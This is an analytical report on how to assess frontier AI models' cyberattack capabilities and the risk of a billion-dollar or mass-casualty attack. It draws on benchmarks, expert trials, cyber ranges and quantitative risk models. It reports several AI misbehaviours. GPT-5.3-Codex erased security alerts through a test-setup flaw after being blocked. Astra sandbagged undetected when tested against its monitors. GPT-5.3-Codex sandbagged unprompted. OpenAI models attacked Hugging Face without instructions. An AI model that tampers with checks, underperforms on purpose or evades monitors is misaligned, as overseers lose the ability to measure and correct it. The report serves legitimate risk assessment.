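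OpenAI wanted more than puzzles because it had found that past incidents causing severe harm had each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden. It picked a test for each. Professional-level puzzles tested discovery. CVE-Bench, a public collection of real flaws in web applications, tested consistency, so OpenAI measured how often a model succeeded on a single attempt. Cyber Range, which had 15 small imitation networks by February 2026, tested automation, and a model passed a network if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

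OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex was the company's best model yet at the professional puzzles. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership still placed it below High because it was not consistent enough. Seven weeks later, GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's "canary thresholds" on all three tests, and OpenAI treated the model as High.

The new model's only clear gain over GPT-5.2-Codex was in Cyber Range, where it got through 12 of the 15 networks and the older model got through eight. On the puzzles, it matched the older model. On CVE-Bench, it scored 90% and the older model scored 87%, but OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be due to chance.

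OpenAI describes strong results on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Such tests are better at excluding a level than at confirming it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an assessor starts out 30% confident that a model is truly High, and that 95% of truly High models and 40% of models somewhat below High would pass all three tests. If the model fails, the assessor's confidence should drop to about 3%. If it passes, confidence should rise only to about 50%, so the assessor can't rule High out, which is what OpenAI wrote about GPT-5.3-Codex. The 3% figure also depends on the testers getting the model's best work out of it, because a truly High model could fail by performing below its ability.

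Outside testing gave the February rating mixed support. Irregular, a laboratory that tests AI models' offensive hacking skill, ran GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which requires models to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. According to OpenAI, the model solved none of the scenarios. On Irregular's shorter tasks, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, did better than GPT-5.3-Codex at simulated network attacks (100% against 86%) and at finding and exploiting flaws (80% against 72%), although Irregular ran the older model with different supporting software. The rating was a reasonable precaution, but it would have been a poor basis for claiming that GPT-5.3-Codex could attack a well-protected company from start to finish.

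Google used similar tests on Gemini 3 Pro and came to the opposite conclusion. Its older benchmark includes 12 hard puzzles, each covering one bottleneck in an attack. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, which took it past the alert threshold. Google had also worked with an outside firm on 13 harder challenges that imitate whole attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Google took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the critical capability level.

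That inference is questionable. Google's level concerns how much a model helps attackers, and a moderately skilled attacker could presumably benefit from a model that handles 11 of 12 bottlenecks, even if the model cannot connect them itself. A model's failure to carry out complete attacks is better evidence that it hasn't reached a level requiring automation, such as OpenAI's, than that it hasn't reached one requiring uplift. Google's experts reviewed the results before deciding, but the company had not yet published details of the 13 challenges, so outsiders could not see how close the model came.

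A result of zero successes is also weaker evidence when the testers made few attempts. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty. If a model fails all 10 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails all 200 of 200, the upper limit is about 1.5%.

Gemini 3 Pro has been superseded, and a finding about Gemini 4 needs evidence on that model. The 2025 result is still a useful example of a model crossing its developer's alert threshold and the developer then explaining why the model had not reached the level itself.

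### Known flaws in real software

OpenAI had stopped using its puzzles and CVE-Bench by the time it tested Astra, because models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The replacement tests mostly use flaws in real software. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Most of the scores come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, and the last row comes from the system card.

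| Test | The model's task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same, with 20 recently disclosed flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in two JavaScript engines, from a set of 183 | 85.4% | 79.1% |
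| SRE-Bench | Work out the inner logic of 262 programs without their source code, at the first attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 components similar to those in OpenAI's own systems | 45.5% | 4.5% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI put in its launch announcement, is the least informative number in the table. Astra reached it even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the test could not have measured any further improvement. Contamination, where a model sees the answers to a test during training, is also a problem. In one example from OpenAI, Astra received the description of an old flaw and its official repair but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different published flaw from memory and used that instead. OpenAI thinks exposure to historical flaws may have inflated the results.

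To get around this, OpenAI built the second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. But the fall from 100% to 39% does not measure contamination alone. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds completely, whereas the newer figure must average over attempts or include partial credit, because 39% of 20 is 7.8, which is not a whole number of flaws. The newer flaws may also be harder. Even so, the 39% is the better starting point for estimating how Astra would do with flaws that defenders have only just learned about.

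Memory cannot explain everything Astra did in that test, because the model also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. Recall is also of little help on Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the 22 flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten of the benchmark's targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. SRE-Bench uses privately written programs to make recall less useful.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym give a model the source code and a description of the flaw, and ExploitGym also provides a sample input that triggers it. These tests therefore measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The closest real-world match is an attacker who reads about a newly published fix and targets organisations that have not installed it yet. That is a real danger, but a high score does not show that the model could find the flaw itself, or do anything useful to an attacker after getting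 in.

Marking can also distort scores. OpenAI found that the public marking program for SEC-Bench Pro could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, which artificially capped scores. OpenAI then added an AI agent to check each solution. A rise in scores from one system card to the next may therefore come partly from a change in marking, so comparing two models within a single card is safer.

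A version of Astra for security work has since scored higher. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced that model on November 5, 2026, for a select group of approved customers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had rated High. It also produced working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 with the same research setup. OpenAI ran all these tests itself, but Mozilla judged one of the results, rating 81 new flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in its Firefox browser as high severity.

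### Expert trials against hardened targets

The strongest evidence for Astra's Critical rating came from trials in which it attacked current software without being told where to look. OpenAI's security experts chose a widely used browser and an operating system, and asked Astra to find new flaws and take over each one. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 assistant agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but the rules barred them from offering ideas or steering the work. This restriction matters because most AI-assisted research of this kind relies on a person to suggest targets and stop the model from wasting time.

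Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the released product, and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's account into one with full control within 12 hours. An attacker using this second method would still need some way onto the machine.

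These trials test the main element of the Critical level, which is finding and exploiting zero-days in hardened systems without human help. They come closer to the definition than any benchmark score does. But the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the experts tried only two kinds of target. OpenAI withheld the products' names and the details of the attacks to protect people whose systems may still be vulnerable. That is sensible, but readers therefore cannot check how well protected the targets were.

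Irregular tested Astra on many more products. In its FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, one of which let an outsider with no account read and change data. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

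This appears to contradict OpenAI's finding, since Critical is about hardened targets, but there are at least two ways to reconcile them. Irregular may mean something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI means by "hardened", which is hard to check without an agreed definition. Or OpenAI may have got better results from Astra, for example by letting it work for more than a day with dozens of assistants. If so, Irregular's tests show only what Astra did not do with the effort it was given, and a determined attacker with a larger budget might do better.

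Both explanations seem plausible, and both may be true. For a legal finding, the specific results are probably safer to rely on than the label. Astra broke into the current release of a major browser without human direction, after a total of 41 hours of work, and found serious new flaws in a range of other products. An assessor can defend those statements without settling whether two targets and Irregular's list amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

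The other route to Critical requires a model to devise and carry out new attack strategies from a high-level goal. The best published evidence for this route comes from CyScenarioBench. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the benchmark in February. By September, Astra had solved nine of the ten challenges at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of the ten and succeeded in 27% of attempts. OpenAI does not say which of the two routes it relied on, but its plain-language summary of the finding describes unknown flaws in well-protected systems, which matches the zero-day route.

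A later card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), makes the basis of a rating easier to trace. It lists the evaluations that informed the company's assessment of Critical cyber capability separately from "additional informational assessments". An assessor should focus mostly on the first group, because a high score in the second may not have influenced the rating.

### Simulated networks with nobody on guard

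A cyber range is an imitation of an organisation's computer network, with user accounts, servers and something worth stealing or disrupting. Unlike puzzles or single software flaws, it can test whether a model can link the steps of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds some of the most demanding ranges, and it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026.

The institute's results also show how much a finding depends on the target. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles. It also finished a 32-step attack on a range called The Last Ones in three of ten runs, and averaged 22 steps. Human professionals need about 20 hours for the full attack. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself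 once someone had already gained access to them.

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has a High rating, finished it in three of ten. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If two models were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, a particular one of them would have at least six of the nine almost one time in five. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to get through Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten runs. That result is the most relevant to the casualty threshold in the law, since a cyberattack on an industrial system could physically injure people.

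A standard objection to ranges is that their designers plant a way in, so a model can assume that a solution exists, which nobody can promise about a real network. The AI Security Institute's newest range, Zero Energy, addresses this objection. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. The network had also been through a security design review, as a careful company's network might, according to the abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

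The successor passed in all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in a row imply a true success rate of at least 78%, again at 95% confidence. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

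There are three reasons for caution. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result describes inherent risk, and customers of the public version would find it much harder to repeat. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. Finally, no security team was watching the network, which is true of most published ranges. OpenAI acknowledged this about its own Cyber Range in February, and added that a real network would contain more clutter, which makes the right path harder to spot.

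Irregular's evasion tests, which measure whether a model can get past detection and other defences, give one of the few hints of how much defenders would matter. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53% on them in February, and by September GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. Over the same period, the score on finding and exploiting flaws rose from 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 100% for Astra. The comparison is rough because Irregular gave the February model only a subset of its challenges, but it suggests that models have improved much faster at finding and exploiting flaws than at getting past defences.

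GPT-5.3-Codex also struggled in the one Cyber Range network where software raises alerts and shuts out an intruder who triggers too many. The model reached its goal, but it had triggered so many alerts that the test blocked it. It then found a mistake in the test setup that let it erase the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed.

Tests on an undefended range are still relevant, because many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, and an attack that takes five hours could be over before anyone arrives in the morning. But a claim about a bank or a power company with a round-the-clock security team needs evidence from a defended target, and the published results contain little of it.

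### How far a score can mislead

OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. Small choices in elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance, can change the result. For example, when GPT-5.3-Codex gave up on a challenge or asked for hints, Irregular restarted it and let it continue, and would have recorded a weaker performance if it had stopped the test there.

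Safeguards make a much larger difference. OpenAI offers vetted defenders a more permissive version of its models through its Daybreak Blue programme. When users asked for test exploits to check whether a flaw was real, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. A low score from the ordinary version would mostly reflect its refusals. An assessor judging inherent risk should look for tests with safeguards off, and use the ordinary version's scores only for residual risk.

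A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that it could sandbag undetected. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. Neither finding shows that sandbagging lowered any cyber score, but both weaken the argument that a model must be safe because it failed a test. Ruling a level out depends entirely on that argument.

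A result described as a "lower bound" can also overstate what a model could do in a real attack, if the model had help in the test that an attacker would not have. It is still a lower bound on the tested task, because the model did that task. Astra remembered old flaws, and GPT-6.2 Astra got a head start. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 puzzles through shortcuts that the designers had not intended, but Google's experts counted both because they judged from the transcripts that it could probably have solved them properly. An assessor should check whether a reported lower bound applies only to the test or also to real attacks.

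The way testers count attempts also matters. OpenAI's Cyber Range counts one success in 16 attempts as a pass, so a model that succeeds on only 10% of attempts would pass about 81% of the time. For some attacks, this is the right measure. If a run costs $50, as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest one did, an attacker could make 20 attempts for $1,000, and a model with a 5% success rate would probably get in at least once. But if the target's staff notice the first failed attempt and close the way in, the attacker gets only one try, and the 5% success rate per attempt is the right measure.

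## Modelling how a capability could lead to a large attack

A test result shows what a model did on a prepared task, but not who might carry out an attack, who the victim would be, or how a first break-in could lead to a disaster. A risk model adds these, and an assessor needs one to draw any conclusion about statutory-scale harm from a capability level. The Frontier Model Forum reports that several developers already do part of this work, which it calls threat modelling, by mapping how different attackers might misuse a model and what harm could follow. Few publish an estimate of how much harm that might be.

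*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine numerical models of crime, sabotage and espionage. Its lead authors work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the research group GovAI, examines one kind of attack in depth.

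### Choosing a scenario

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues took their attackers from a scale that RAND, an American research institute, devised to grade hacking operations by the people, time and money behind them. They grouped targets by what attackers want from them and how exposed they are, and took the attack methods from records of real incidents. There were too many combinations to model, so they kept those that were common in past data and in which they expected AI to help, and dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates. Four cybersecurity experts helped them choose the final nine scenarios.

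The table also gives Halstead and Righetti's estimates of how many actors in the world can reach each level but no higher. These estimates are very rough because they come from a small survey.

| Level | Roughly equivalent to | Actors | Murray and colleagues' scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | About 1 million | Invoice fraud through phishing |
| OC2 | One capable hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 | Data theft with bought passwords; stealing logins to sell |
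| OC3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million | 100–1,000 | Overloading websites; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large one |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and state backing | 10–50 | Sabotage of a small and of a large infrastructure operator |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts with years and $1 billion | About 5 | Espionage |

These selection rules suit a broad picture of cybercrime better than a finding under SB 53, because common attacks are mostly small. In the two ransomware scenarios, the attackers want an average of about $100,000 from a small company and $1 million from a large one, so a single attack would normally fall far short of the legal threshold. For the legal question, it makes more sense to start by asking what kind of single attack could cost more than $1 billion or seriously injure more than 50 people.

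Halstead and Righetti came close to doing this. They chose worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, so the attacker does not have to break into each one. They concentrated on worms that wipe or encrypt data because two of these, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, were plausibly the most costly cyberattacks ever. A single release can reach hundreds of thousands of machines, which fits the single-incident requirement much better than a wave of separate frauds.

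Both studies measure harm in dollars, so they do not address the statute's casualty threshold. Halstead and Righetti also leave out attacks that cause physical damage, which they consider very difficult. That judgement may need revisiting now that a version of Mythos Preview has completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, although most such simulations have no defenders.

Both studies also assume a human attacker who uses AI, while the cyber part of SB 53 covers attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human supervision. A hacker who spends three months writing a worm with an AI model's help is probably supervising the AI, so the provision may not apply even if the worm causes $10 billion in damage. An assessor can still use the risk model for the worm, but has to add a factor for the share of such attacks that the AI would carry out by itself.

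If the concern is a model that attacks without anyone's instructions, as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face, the assessor would have to estimate how often the model would start an attack rather than the number of willing attackers. SaferAI's researchers told a reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, their online summary of the project, that they are taking a different and more qualitative approach to that kind of risk.

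### Finding the stage that limits attackers

The next step is to divide the attack into stages. One common scheme, the Cyberattack Chain, has seven, from researching the target to achieving the final goal. Murray and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hacking methods into 14 "tactics", such as gaining entry, obtaining higher privileges and moving from machine to machine. They included a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would ruin the attack.

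The probability that the whole attack succeeds is then the product of the probabilities of its stages, each one assuming that the earlier stages worked:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker wants to sabotage a factory. The attacker has a 30% chance of getting into the office network, then a 50% chance of gaining administrator rights, a 40% chance of spreading to other machines, a 10% chance of crossing into the network that controls the machinery, and a 60% chance of doing serious damage there. The chance that all five steps succeed is 0.36%. An AI model that made entry certain would raise this to 1.2%. A model that instead improved only the crossing, from 10% to 40%, would raise it from 0.36% to 1.44%.

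The crossing is the bottleneck, so a new capability can make the most difference there. A model that does very well in tests of the other stages could add less risk than one that is only decent at the crossing. Once AI has made the crossing easier, getting in becomes the hardest stage, and the assessor has to look for the bottleneck again.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger is AI reducing the money, time or rare skill that attacks require. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. To find such bottlenecks, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, selected seven typical kinds of attack, and used records of past breaches and experts' estimates to identify the stages that are expensive, slow or dependent on rare skill. They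 then chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges to match those stages. In principle, comparing the time, skill and success rate at each stage with and without AI gives a score for how much easier the attack has become.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now long out of date. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but in only 6% of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and did not yet give them breakthrough abilities. In Irregular's 2026 tests, by contrast, Astra did much better at exploiting flaws than at evasion. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but the hard part for AI seems to have moved from exploiting flaws to avoiding detection. An assessor who relied on the 2025 analysis would probably misidentify the remaining obstacle.

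SaferAI's researchers found a similar shift in their model of ransomware attacks on small companies. Obtaining higher privileges was a bigger obstacle than moving from machine to machine for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers using the AI of late 2025.

For worms, Halstead and Righetti identified a single bottleneck, which they call an elite exploit. It works against software on more than 10 million systems, needs no action by the victim, and gives a remote attacker administrator-level control. Their best evidence comes from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other people had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya, so the rest of the worm was evidently much easier to build. Most of the experts and forecasters they surveyed agreed, and many thought the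 exploit was at least ten times harder than any other part.

Worms are unusually easy to model because a test of exploit development directly measures ability at the stage that holds most attackers back. Espionage and attacks on infrastructure depend on a much broader set of skills, so a single test result is less informative about them.

### Turning test results into probabilities

The assessor now needs a number for how far the model eases the bottleneck. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which some attackers have the model and others do not. Such trials are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one of a national intelligence service attacking its usual targets. A trial also cannot measure a model that does not exist yet. Researchers therefore ask experts to estimate the effect, as the nuclear industry does for accidents that are too rare to observe. *A Methodology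 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes SaferAI's method in full, presents expert estimation as an intermediate step. A formula that calculated risk directly from a model's capabilities would be preferable if it were possible to write one.

Murray and colleagues used human experts for one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to take part. To represent AI capability, they used two sets of tests: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each set. The experts then estimated how likely attackers would be to get through a particular stage of the attack if they had an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one.

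For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The scenario had ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI capability for each, so every expert answered 50 questions. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again on their own. Estimating this one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

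To combine the answers, the researchers built a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the likely values of the second. The test scores are at the top, with arrows to the probability of each stage, the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. When a user enters a different score, the estimates that depend on it change too. Where either of two methods would be enough to get through a stage, the network uses the rule P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), so two independent methods that each work 30% of the time give a 51% chance. The final figure comes from a simple product:

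Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

Jackson and colleagues also recommend Bayesian networks for setting cyber risk thresholds, with evaluation results as one of the inputs.

Murray and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, because multiplying the experts' best guesses would hide how unsure they were. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. The results of all the runs form a distribution, which gives an average and a plausible range. Each run uses only one expert because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect large losses. Mixing experts' answers in the same run would tend to cancel out such leanings and make the final range too narrow.

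The width of an expert's range can matter as much as the best guess. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose an attack would most likely cause $4 million in damage but could cause anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. The mean is $19.5 million. If the highest value were $10 million instead, the mean would be $4.5 million.

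This helps to explain why AI appeared to lower the risk in two of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues did not have the resources for human panels on the other eight scenarios, so they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. According to these estimates, the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs, and lowered it for espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. But they also tended to give much narrower ranges than the researchers had used for attackers without AI, which pulled down the averages. The apparent fall in risk is therefore probably at least partly an artefact.

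In the small-company scenario, where the two can be compared, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when the risk model multiplies its factors, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

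Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both sets of tests, and that estimate was much higher still. For sabotage of large infrastructure, the simulated experts thought that the AI of late 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that the hypothetical AI probably could. Many cyber tests have since become too easy for OpenAI's models, so the hypothetical AI may now be a better guide to the risk from current models.

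Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not answer the single-incident question, because it is an average yearly loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, enormous attacks may account for a large share of the expected harm and are hard to estimate by intuition. They add that decision-makers might prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

### Estimating the chance of one very large attack

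Halstead and Righetti estimated a probability of that kind. They sorted potential attackers into five classes, which match the levels in the table above. For each class, they multiplied the probability that its members could launch a damaging worm in a given year by the probability that at least one of them would want to. If p₁ to p₅ are the results, then

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

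Each bracket is the chance that one class does not attack. Adding the five attack probabilities instead would double-count years in which more than one class attacks. Multiplying the formula's result by the damage from an attack gives the expected loss from the first attack. Halstead and Righetti count only the first attack because a major worm might prompt better security or inspire copycats, and they could not predict which.

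They then supposed that a new AI model enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download this model without safeguards. In this scenario, the expected yearly loss from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.

Survey participants also estimated the overall probability directly. The main round, which began in July 2025, included eight cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 at 41% if such an AI model existed, 3.5 times the estimate without it. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the estimate without the model.

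These probabilities are high, but an assessor can't apply them to a model just because its developer has rated it Critical. They are conditional on a model having a specified effect on moderately skilled hackers and being free for anyone to use. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that a downloadable version of Mythos Preview without safeguards would meet the first condition, although they haven't investigated this in depth. The median expert had expected AI to meet that condition in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, and both forecasts now look too late.

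### Who has access, and who would try

Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can use everything the AI can do. For a finding about residual risk, an assessor needs to relax that assumption. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. Since an attacker who fails to get the model can still attack without it, the calculation should be:

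Added risk = P(access) × (risk with the model − risk without it)

If the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is 1% without the model and 4% when every attacker has it, and safeguards let a fifth of attackers through, the model raises the chance by 0.6 percentage points.

The obvious weakness is the assumption that the fifth who get through are typical. Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected safeguards to hold back mainly less skilled attackers, while more sophisticated ones would often get around them. If those who get through are also the most able to cause a disaster, the true addition is larger than 0.6 points. A better model would estimate access separately for each class of attacker.

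Developers' refusal rates are an imperfect source for this estimate. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of requests that could serve either defence or attack, has 430 tasks, each with three phases: analysing a flaw, showing how to trigger it, and building a working exploit. It scores answers by how much they reduce the work left for someone who wants to misuse the flaw, and finds that current models do not yet separate low-risk from high-risk requests well enough. A model could therefore refuse most requests, including many from defenders, and still answer some of those that would help an attacker most. An assessor needs the refusal rate for requests that would help with the step that most limits the attacker.

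If a developer has not released a model, customers add no risk, but the assessor still has to estimate the risk from theft and from the developer's own use.

The evidence on how many people would try is mostly historical. Halstead and Righetti reviewed 17 major worms released between 1998 and 2023. Before 2005, hobbyists and other low-skilled hackers released many of them, and some apparently wanted only to cause disruption or show off. Microsoft and others then improved their security, and major worms became rare. This suggests that most such people still wanted to launch worms but no longer could, so AI that restored the ability could lead them to start again. States have more reason to hold back because a worm can spread to their own countries and allies, though they might use one during a war.

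The estimated chance of an attack can depend heavily on how willing people are assumed to be to launch one. Suppose AI gives 10,000 people the ability to launch a worm that causes a billion dollars in damage, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then about 39% a year. If each person's chance is 1 in 2 million, it falls to 0.5%. Nobody can directly measure which rate is closer to the truth, and the historical record narrows the range only a little.

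### What defenders gain

The skills that help attackers also help the people who repair software. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers' frameworks are concerned with capabilities that could shift the balance towards attackers, so an assessor has to consider both sides. Murray and colleagues held defences constant because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner. This was a reasonable simplification for a first attempt, but it will overstate the risk wherever defenders respond quickly.

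In Halstead and Righetti's analysis, attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws, and the balance between them depends partly on whether they find the same ones. If they do, defenders can repair the flaws that attackers would have used. AI can also help attackers write exploits faster and defenders write repairs faster. Users must then install the repairs, which still takes time, and AI does less to speed up this last stage.

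They think it plausible that 90% of users of widely used software install a repair within two weeks to three months of its release. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, 80% of servers had the repair after ten days, and more than 92% after 23 days. The remaining servers were still exposed, and even that small a share can be enough for a worm to spread.

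Halstead and Righetti therefore expect a new model with these skills to increase the risk in the first weeks or months after its release. The longer-term effect is less clear. Software companies can use the model to find flaws before they ship a product, and as new versions replace old ones, defenders should plausibly start to benefit after 6 to 12 months.

These gains cannot simply cancel out the harm in a legal finding. If a model makes a billion-dollar attack more likely for three months and less likely for the following three years, the total risk may fall and the release may be good policy, but the risk of a catastrophic incident is still higher during those three months. An assessor should state the period a probability covers, because a five-year average could hide the months of higher risk. Halstead and Righetti recommend that developers consider expected costs over about six to 12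 months when they set capability thresholds.

A developer can also help defenders by giving them a model before releasing it openly. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving vetted defenders an unrestricted model four months before its open release. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted four months was long enough.

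### Comparing a model with others already available

All the estimates of added risk so far depend on what attackers would otherwise use. Murray and colleagues compare attackers who have AI with attackers for whom it makes no real difference. Halstead and Righetti's baseline is a world in which AI stops improving. Google may also consider similar models that are already public when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable (see the section on capability levels). A model that looks dangerous against Murray and colleagues' baseline can therefore look harmless when compared with similar public models.

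Comparing a model with public ones makes sense for a single release decision, because withholding the model does little if criminals can download an equally good one without safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models by some months, so even a developer whose model has no equal today can argue that releasing it only brings the danger forward. If a release raises the annual chance of a billion-dollar attack by one percentage point, and a downloadable equivalent appears six months later, the release still adds about half a percentage point of risk in total.

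The argument that attackers could use another model instead holds only if that model is equally capable at the stage that limits them. A model with similar average scores may still be unable to develop an elite exploit, so it would not be a substitute for someone who wants to launch a worm. The other model must also be as easy to obtain. Releasing an unprotected model could still cause harm if the only equivalent is closed and has strong safeguards.

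The more serious objection is that every developer can point to another developer's model. Suppose five companies offer equivalent models, and the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 5% if at least one is available and zero if none is. If any one company withdrew its model, the chance would still be 5%, so each could truthfully report that its own model adds no risk, even though the five together add five percentage points.

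Shapley values, a method from game theory, are a standard way to divide up a joint effect like this. Murray and colleagues use them to work out how much each factor in their models contributes to the rise in risk, and the same method could be applied to the companies. Each company's share would be the average of what its release adds across every order in which the five could have released their models. The first release always adds five points and the others add nothing, so each company gets one point. This describes the companies' joint responsibility more fairly than five zeros, although it would not show how much any one company's withdrawal would achieve.

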